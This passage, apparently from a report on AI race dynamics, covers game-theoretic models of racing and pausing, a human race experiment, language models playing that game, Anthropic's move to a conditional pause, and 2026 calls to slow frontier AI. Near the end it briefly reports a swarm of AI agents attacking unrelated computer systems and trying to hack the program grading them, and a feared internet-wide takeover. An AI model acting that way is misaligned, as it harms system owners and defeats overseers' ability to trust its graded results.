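| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | any C | 1.4 |
| State behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

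Two evenly matched states are in a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. When the states are unequal, a moratorium is easier to reach than the figure of 16.4 suggests. If C is above 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The state behind then races if C is below 3.6 and pauses too if C is at least 3.6.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold for a level state with a racing rival falls from 8.9 to 5.9. If σ doubles, it falls to 2.2. A more dangerous race does not necessarily make pausing more attractive, because states in this model gain speed by giving up safety. If racing carries a 30 percent risk, the pausing state wins less than 5 percent of the time, and C must be at least 21 for pausing to be worthwhile.

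The most important assumption is that a pausing state can still win. If it could not, pausing would leave the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent and give up any chance of victory, so no value of C would justify it. The condition therefore better describes a slower, fully safe program than a complete halt.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, citing opinion polls, statements by researchers and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers a loss of control several times worse than a rival's victory.

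### Less time for safety research

In these models, a state's precautions slow it down, but the pace of development does not change what safety research can achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that faster development reduces what safety research can achieve. If racing doubles the speed of development, AI systems at each level of capability stay at the frontier for half as long. Researchers then have half as much time to study those systems or use them for safety work before stronger ones arrive, so less safety research is complete at each new level. Competition may also draw people and computing power away from safety.

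Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs advanced AI, both to study and as a research assistant, so slower development would also slow safety research. But at a slower pace, researchers would still get each system, though later, and could work with it for longer. The reply would succeed only if safety research depended on the capability of the available systems and hardly at all on time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some safeguards, such as laws and international agreements, need time that better AI cannot replace. Tests for dangerous behaviour also achieve little if a state will not stop when a system fails them.

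A state that slows down may lose its lead to a rival that does not. Slowing down adds time only while the slower state still sets the capability frontier. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and halves its speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after 24 months, at a level the leader would otherwise have reached in 12. The leader has therefore delayed the frontier by 12 months, the length of its lead. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would catch up after 12 months and the delay would be the same.

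If the leading state slows down and its rival overtakes it, the rival's pace and precautions then determine the danger. The delay lowers the total risk if the rival uses the safety research done in the meantime, or is about as careful as the former leader. If the rival is much more reckless, the change of leader could cancel the benefit. The size of the American lead over China, which would determine how much time the United States could gain by slowing down, is disputed.

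Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. They also doubt that a small lead would bring the military dominance that advocates of racing expect. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, for instance. If this doubt is justified, W is smaller than those advocates assume, and the case for restraint is stronger.

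They summarise the disagreement in payoffs for one of two states.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Case against racing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The upper row is a prisoners' dilemma and the lower row is a stag hunt. With the lower payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Only the order of the payoffs is meant seriously, so the one-in-three figure is just an illustration. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that the problem is one of trust. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, as advocates of racing believe, a race toward it would also increase the danger of war between great powers.

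### Making an agreement hold

Trust matters less if states can detect violations quickly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, examine agreements that rely on AI chips with built-in devices for proving how their owners use them. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If winning a race is worth V, a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the state that breaks the agreement wins with probability q if there is no catastrophe, then breaking it does not pay as long as

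V · (1 − d) · q < 1.

If V is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, the agreement holds unless breaking it gives a state more than a 74 percent chance of winning. Rapid detection keeps that chance closer to 50 percent. Restraint depends on how far a player can get before its rival notices, as with the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Assuming that defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are. If defeat were worth 0.5, a state would have less to fear from losing a race, and it would break the agreement if its chance of winning were above 61 percent.

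## Race experiments with people and language models

Most of the race models assume that players calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival's pace. Participants played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. Each player carried only their own risk, unlike in the climate experiments, where everyone in a group faced the same threshold and loss.

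### The rules

In every round, both players choose at the same time between a safe step, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe step, which advances them by 1.5. Choosing the safe step is the safety buffer in this game. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if the players are tied, each gets 50.

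An unsafe step also earns 1.4 points more than a safe one in that round, whatever the rival does. But it raises the chance of a setback, which wipes out everything the player has earned in the race. That chance is the share of the player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a player who comes second keeps its small earnings however many unsafe steps it took.

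The table shows what one player can expect in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Player's steps | Rival's steps | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all safe | all safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| one unsafe, the rest safe | all safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| all unsafe | all unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| one safe, the rest unsafe | all unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A single unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it carries little risk, so players who always play safe are easy to exploit at all three levels. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player facing a reckless rival does better to stay half a step behind than to catch up, because the loser cannot suffer a setback. When the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent, two players do better if both play safe than if both play unsafe. At 10 percent, both do slightly better playing unsafe.

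Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, and 340 people finished the game. Each received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5, at £2 per 100 points. After every round, players saw both sides' choices, progress and accumulated risk.

### When unsafe play spreads

The game derives from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, players from a large population race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that have earned others more, rather than working out a best response. Some always play safe and some always play unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with a safe step and then copy their rival's last move.

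In this model, the race ends when someone has completed a fixed number of steps. An unsafe player moves s times as fast as a safe one and has a probability p of losing everything. If the race is short, the prize for winning outweighs anything the players earn along the way. Let the prize be worth 1 per unit of time to a safe player who wins it alone. Two safe players then get 1/2 each, and two unsafe players get (1 − p)s/2 each, because they finish sooner but may suffer a setback. Safety is better for both if

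p > 1 − 1/s.

This is not enough for safety to spread. Suppose half the population is safe and half is unsafe. A safe player gets 1/2 against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one, for an average of 1/4. An unsafe player gets (1 − p)s against a safe player and (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one, for an average of (1 − p) · 3s/4. Safety does better only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

In the experiment, unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, which puts these limits at 33 and 78 percent. Between these limits, imitation leads the population to unsafe play even though everyone would earn more if everyone played safe. Conditional safety does not help in a short race, because the lead an unsafe player gains in the first step is enough to win the prize.

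More competitors make this conflict worse. With five teams in each race, the lower limit is still 33 percent, but the upper limit rises to 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which beats all the safe ones.

In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and an unsafe player gains little from one round's head start over a conditionally safe rival. Han and colleagues give an example in which each safe step costs a quarter of the benefit the two players share each round. If nobody detects or punishes unsafe play, their formulas imply that conditionally safe players prevail over unsafe ones once p exceeds 25 percent. But when p is below 50 percent, the players would earn more if they were all unsafe. Competition can therefore also make players more cautious than is good for them, although this comparison leaves out any harm to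 outsiders.

These results assume that every company is equally likely to race against every other. Simulations in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) showed much less unsafe play when a few companies had many competitors and most had only a few. Arranging companies in a regular grid, where each had the same number of competitors, made almost no difference.

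For the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy to the model that starts with an unsafe step and then copies the rival. When players readily copy successful strategies, the model with this addition predicts almost constant unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent.

### What people did

People's choices changed much less than that. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe step 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The preregistered comparison, between 60 and 90 percent, showed no difference. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured before the race with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose the unsafe step.

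The researchers added the 10 percent version after the first results differed from their predictions. Its higher rate of unsafe play is statistically significant in a direct comparison with either of the other versions, but not in regressions that control for participants' backgrounds. The three versions ran on different dates and drew different groups of people. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The drop from 64 to 56 percent is therefore weak evidence that people responded to the risk.

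The model can come close to these rates if its players have only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often try strategies at random. But randomness pulls any prediction toward the middle, where the observed rates already were, so this agreement is only weak evidence for the model.

The findings about a rival's pace come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their registered predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that a player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe as when the rival had just played safe. If a player had a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe step, that chance would rise to about 70 percent after an unsafe one.

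Part of this association may reflect differences between pairs. The effect is smaller in another regression, which gives each pair its own general tendency to play unsafe. For a player who is level with the rival and last played safe, a rival's unsafe step raises the odds of playing unsafe by about a third, compared with about four fifths in the main analysis. The smaller estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. But players were paired at random, so some differences between pairs may have arisen because players copied each other early on.

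Being behind had a weaker effect, despite the paper's title. When both players had last played safe, each full step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 57 percent. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again. Averaged over all situations, the experiment shows no clear effect of position.

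Unsafe steps put players in front, so the leaders include many people who are inclined to play unsafe anyway. This can hide a tendency for players to take more risks when they are behind.

Players who opened with an unsafe step also had about 34 percent higher odds of playing unsafe later. After controlling for the rival's last move and the players' positions, the figure falls to about 24 percent and is no longer clearly different from zero. An aggressive opening may therefore matter partly because the rival responds to it. But every choice depends on the whole history of the race, so none of these figures measures the effect of a single move.

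### A risk that only its taker bears

In this game, a rival's unsafe steps can make a player lose the prize but cannot cause the player a setback. The experiment therefore shows how a rival's pace can lead a player to take risks, but not how people would behave if one player's recklessness could ruin both. A careful participant could not make the other safer, and had no reason to fear that the other's carelessness would make caution pointless.

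Because only winners can suffer a setback, someone who expects to lose risks nothing by playing unsafe and earns 1.4 points more in each round. Weak teams in the 2013 model take more risks for a similar reason. Participants who fell behind may have played unsafe to catch up, as Fernández Domingos and Han suggest, or because they noticed that losers can't suffer a setback.

Han and colleagues examined a version of their model in which a setback also destroys part or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race, the limits of 33 and 78 percent stay the same, because a safe player who has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to lose. This setback is much milder than the shared disasters in many AI race models, which also destroy what players had before the race or would have kept after losing it.

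### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the game to seven language models, with copies of the same model racing each other (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54 percent for its GPT-5.4-nano. The rate was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models.

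The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe steps for people and for the five models with published figures at each level.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
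| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. At each level of risk, this was better for the pair than the opposite extreme.

People varied more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's.

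A language model whose average is close to people's can still respond differently to its rival. In a statistical model that predicted people's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight. The figure was only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to the human one, and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which came closest to people on this measure. But two copies of the same language model tend to behave alike, so a player's choice can match its rival's last move without being a response to it.

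Instructions had a much larger effect than these differences might suggest. Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Between the two extremes, the share of unsafe steps rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A low rate of unsafe play in this game is therefore poor evidence that a model would stay cautious under other instructions.

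It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. This model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models might have done much better or worse.

### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano.

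| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies, although one might expect a steady rise from the evolutionary model. But this is a weak test, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt, and each combination of language model, risk and group size had only ten races.

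When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe step 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were much closer, at 84 and 87 percent. When the prompt described the executive as very willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for companies in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal arose because the copies that chose the unsafe step most often had moved into the lead. An experiment would have to assign leads at random to separate the effect of position from the behaviour that produced it.

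## Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its published reason was that a careful company that pauses alone can leave the world less safe. This can happen in the 2013 race model but not in Gan's race between three laboratories, where one laboratory's restraint achieves about a quarter of what joint restraint would.

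### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. It covered catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths. The policy paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models approached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels.

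The early policy also contained a literal safety buffer. Anthropic's tests were supposed to leave room for models to scale sixfold before reaching the next danger level. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement, because the science of testing could not support precise predictions. It also raised the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six. At a steady pace of development, doubling the interval doubles the buffer a developer needs.

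The promise to pause was never quite unconditional. Williams and Freund trace its exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger levels, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Many people nevertheless took the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

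### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It now recommends, but does not promise, the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. It has replaced its promise to pause with a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

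According to Williams and Freund, the change also weakened Anthropic's default safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give much the same result when everyone knows what the rivals are doing, but when nobody knows, only the old rule keeps the strong safeguards in place.

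Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Both statements remain in the July 2026 version.

The announcement gives other reasons. Anthropic had hoped that a model's crossing of a danger level would persuade governments and other companies to act (Anthropic, 2026). But it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial left the matter unclear, and more powerful models were available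 by the time it ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a personal account of the rewrite by Karnofsky, who led it. It puts less weight on rivals than the policy does and more on flaws in the old design. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next danger levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. Finding a model dangerous would therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find otherwise. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

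This argument differs from the one about weak rivals because a rule can distort a company's risk assessments even if the company has no competitors, as long as stopping is expensive.

### What Anthropic will do about its rivals

The remaining promises are in an appendix on competitors. The table summarises that appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the current version on December 2.

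| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed these rivals' overall safeguards, and delay until it does |
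| Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

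Anthropic's promise for when it leads matches the 2013 model, in which a team with a large enough lead can take full safety precautions. Anthropic would use up its lead on precautions and then stop waiting. But the condition is strict, since the promise no longer holds if a rival will "soon" have such a model. Anthropic's recent lead may not qualify. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described that lead as several months long and said that the company had probably given up a significant part of it.

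The second promise also depends on all the relevant rivals, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. If four rivals each have an independent 80 percent chance of showing that their safeguards are strong, the chance that all four do so is 41 percent.

The table has no row for rivals with weaker safeguards, although Anthropic gave this case as its reason for the change. Anthropic does not promise to pause then, but writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. If it goes ahead while AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies this partly by the danger from other companies' models, it must publish a report that explains its reasoning, compares its safeguards with its rivals', and describes what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term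 Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses careless rivals more directly. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

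This clause takes effect only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic gave up its promise before any rival had. It also sets a minimum level of safety, somewhat above that of the least careful developer, but this minimum falls if that developer becomes less careful, so a company could meet it and still become much less safe than before. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

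Google DeepMind warns, out of the same concern, that its protections will work well only if other organisations provide similar ones. The February 2025 version of its framework added that whether the company adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it did not set conditions like OpenAI's for that decision.

### When a lone buffer raises the total risk

A short calculation shows what Anthropic's argument requires. Suppose a careful company and a rival are racing, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the careful company wins, the risk of disaster is *a* without a safety buffer and *a′* with one. If the rival wins, the risk is *b*. The buffer slows the careful company, so the rival's chance of winning rises from *q* to *q′*.

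The total risk is (1 − q)a + qb without the buffer and (1 − q′)a′ + q′b with it. The buffer therefore raises the total risk only if

(q′ − q)(b − a′) > (1 − q)(a − a′).

The right side is what the buffer would achieve if the careful company still won just as often. The left side is the added danger from the races that the rival wins because of the buffer.

Suppose the buffer cuts the careful company's risk from 20 to 10 percent, the rival's risk is 40 percent, and the rival has a 20 percent chance of finishing first if the company keeps no buffer. Without the buffer, the total risk is 24 percent. The buffer raises the total risk only if it increases the rival's chance of finishing first to more than about 47 percent. The table shows how this limit changes with the rival's risk.

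| Rival's risk | Rival's chance of finishing first above which the buffer does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | none |
| 25% | 73% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 60% | 36% |

When the rival's risk is 20 percent, the buffer can't do harm even if it guarantees that the rival wins. The buffer can do harm only if the rival is more dangerous than the careful company would have been without a buffer, not just less careful than the company is with one.

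The length of the delay matters just as much. In Gan's race, each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so the careful company would have to delay by about 17 months to raise the rival's chance from 20 to 47 percent. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next model in November 2026, would raise the rival's chance to just under 22 percent. That delay would lower the total risk if it reduced the company's own risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

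But a two-year pause would raise the rival's chance of finishing first to 60 percent. Even if the pause halved the careful company's risk, the total risk would rise from 24 to 28 percent. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared than against a delay of weeks or a few months.

But the value of a head start in Gan's model is an assumption. If each month counted four times as much, a delay of just over four months would reach the 47 percent limit.

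*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of how Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models. Anthropic first had them in February 2026, but until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei believes Anthropic lost much of its lead because of this delay. By October, Anthropic was reporting that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to keep a unilateral buffer in the same months that it dropped its promise to do so. It doesn't show whether the delay raised or lowered the total risk, which also depends on how dangerous the rivals were and what the partners fixed in the meantime.

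The calculation also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Anthropic's policy starts from the premise that the overall risk depends on what many developers do. Each may add its own danger, as in Gan's model, for instance if criminals can misuse any of several companies' models. In that case, a safety buffer kept by only one company does harm only if it makes rivals more dangerous, perhaps because the careful company can no longer afford its safety research.

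### Two companies with the same excuse

Any company can make this argument about the others. Suppose two companies each carry a risk of 20 percent without a buffer and 10 percent with one, but each believes that its rival's risk is 40 percent. Each may then drop its buffer, believing that this is better for the world. The risk is then 20 percent whoever wins, when it would have been 10 percent if both had kept their buffers. The argument works only if the rival is more dangerous than the company itself would be without a buffer. If neither company keeps a buffer, this can't be true for both.

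Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. Karnofsky replies that little would be lost, because such a policy would not make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. A company that made the promise only to look good would abandon it as soon as it became burdensome. Karnofsky would rather have companies compete on the quality of their published risk reports and safety goals.

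Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoners' dilemma in which Anthropic announces that it will defect first. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. That is a reason to expect a pause to improve their chances of winning, but it isn't evidence that they would be more dangerous than Anthropic, and Karnofsky declines to name them.

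The argument is harder to make for a company that sets the pace itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but defends Anthropic's position with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and puts pressure on others to copy them. For instance, Amodei reports that rivals become much more interested in a practice when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. If this effect is strong, a lead makes rivals safer, and losing that lead does more harm than the calculation above implies. But the same reasoning can justify almost any effort to stay ahead.

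In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the loss of the unilateral commitments and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the exchange that followed. Amodei defended the change of policy as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the remark better. He also defended the company more broadly by listing recent decisions that had cost it money and made AI safer.

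### A company that judges its own case

Anthropic decides for itself how dangerous its models are, how strong its rivals' safeguards are and how large its lead is. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in the appendix applies, and will have to use its judgement. An error about the rival can change the conclusion about whether a buffer does harm. In the example above, a buffer that raises the rival's chance of winning to 60 percent does harm if the rival's risk is 40 percent, but not if it is 25 percent.

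Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers would need to judge the risk, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework", and suggest that it could do more to help create independent reviewers.

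Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about the threshold that activates the first two promises. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

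On November 10 Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where research is heading rather than a single model. But the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic expects or when, so outsiders cannot tell how soon the promises might apply. Anthropic had also revised the definition in July and conceded that the threshold was hard to put into practice.

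Karnofsky argues that the old policy made the problem of self-judgement worse, and that staff can report an unfavourable finding more honestly when it no longer forces the company to stop. This is plausible for findings about Anthropic's own models. But the new policy also gives Anthropic an incentive to find a rival careless, which the old policy did only in its exceptions. Anthropic may have to delay if it concludes that its rivals are careful, but it is free to continue if it concludes that one of them is careless.

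### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional promises can help when companies would hold back if they expected others to. In the example of two developers at 40 percent danger, each does best to keep its buffer if its rival keeps one. A believable promise by one developer to match the other would remove the other's main reason to drop its buffer. Anthropic hopes its promises will help avoid an unintended race to the bottom if other developers also invest in showing that they are safe. Karnofsky expects Anthropic would publish its evidence, or offer to share it privately with the relevant parties, if it could rule out catastrophic harm from misaligned AI.

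If every company promised strong safeguards only after seeing strong evidence of everyone else's, none would have to go first, and all could keep their promises without ever improving their safeguards. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can get stuck in a similar way when each waits for proof that the other has stopped.

The promises also depend on others believing them. Williams and Freund report that some people trust Anthropic's commitments less since the change, because the earlier ones had looked firmer than they were. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions, with small advantages and small drawbacks, rather than a robust solution to a coordination problem. He opposed a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had positive evidence about its rivals, because it could have forced the company into a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

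### What a public pause might change

So far we have assumed that the careful company's actions don't affect the rival's risk, but a public pause might. If the rival in the main example responded with better safeguards and its risk fell from 40 to 30 percent, the buffer would do harm only if the rival's chance of winning were above 70 percent, instead of 47. If the careful company instead lost its influence on the industry and the rival's risk rose to 50 percent, the buffer would do harm if that chance were above 35 percent.

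A pause might also lead to a law. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a report would have the same effect if it found the risk unacceptably high but still justified going ahead. Even so, they came to prefer the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and using the old policy's exception instead would have given it a reason to play down the danger it was adding.

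Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic paused in the political climate of February 2026, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. A company would probably come to believe that its models were dangerous long before it could convince anyone else. Karnofsky adds that the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw, so a company that gives up its lead may lose some of its influence over the rules. He objects mainly to promising a pause in advance, and does not rule out pausing to raise the alarm under other circumstances.

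These are predictions about politics, and a modest chance of success could outweigh them. Suppose the two-year pause would by itself raise the total risk from 24 to 28 percent, but might also lead to a common rule that cut every developer's risk to 10 percent. The pause would lower the expected risk if the chance of getting such a rule were above about 22 percent.

Amodei still considered a general halt neither feasible nor desirable in November 2026, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he did not make that depend on what its rivals do.

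## The calls of 2026 to slow frontier AI

In the second half of 2026, executives and staff at the leading AI companies began asking for limits that would bind all of those companies. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Step | Whom it binds | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees' letter | Nobody | Asks for an international effort |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic, which promises to admit outside evaluators | Proposed, none in force |
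| September 29 | White House Accord | Six companies, by a voluntary promise | None |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic now; every company near the frontier if Congress adopts its proposals | A short wait and a delayed training run at Anthropic; stronger limits in the proposed law |

### The letter and the first essay

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, including Amodei and several chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, but promised nothing themselves. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the objections that quickly followed, including that the industry wanted Washington to stop work the companies could stop on their own.

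This objection does not distinguish between a safety buffer that one company keeps alone and a rule that applies to every company. As in Gan's race, a company can lose by slowing down alone but gain if its rivals slow down too, so it can sincerely want a limit that it would not adopt alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

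Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of that time about controlling stronger ones. They can learn much more from current models, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The case for delay depends on this claim, as it does in Gan's model.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the second and third steps would limit speed, and Anthropic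 could not take either alone.

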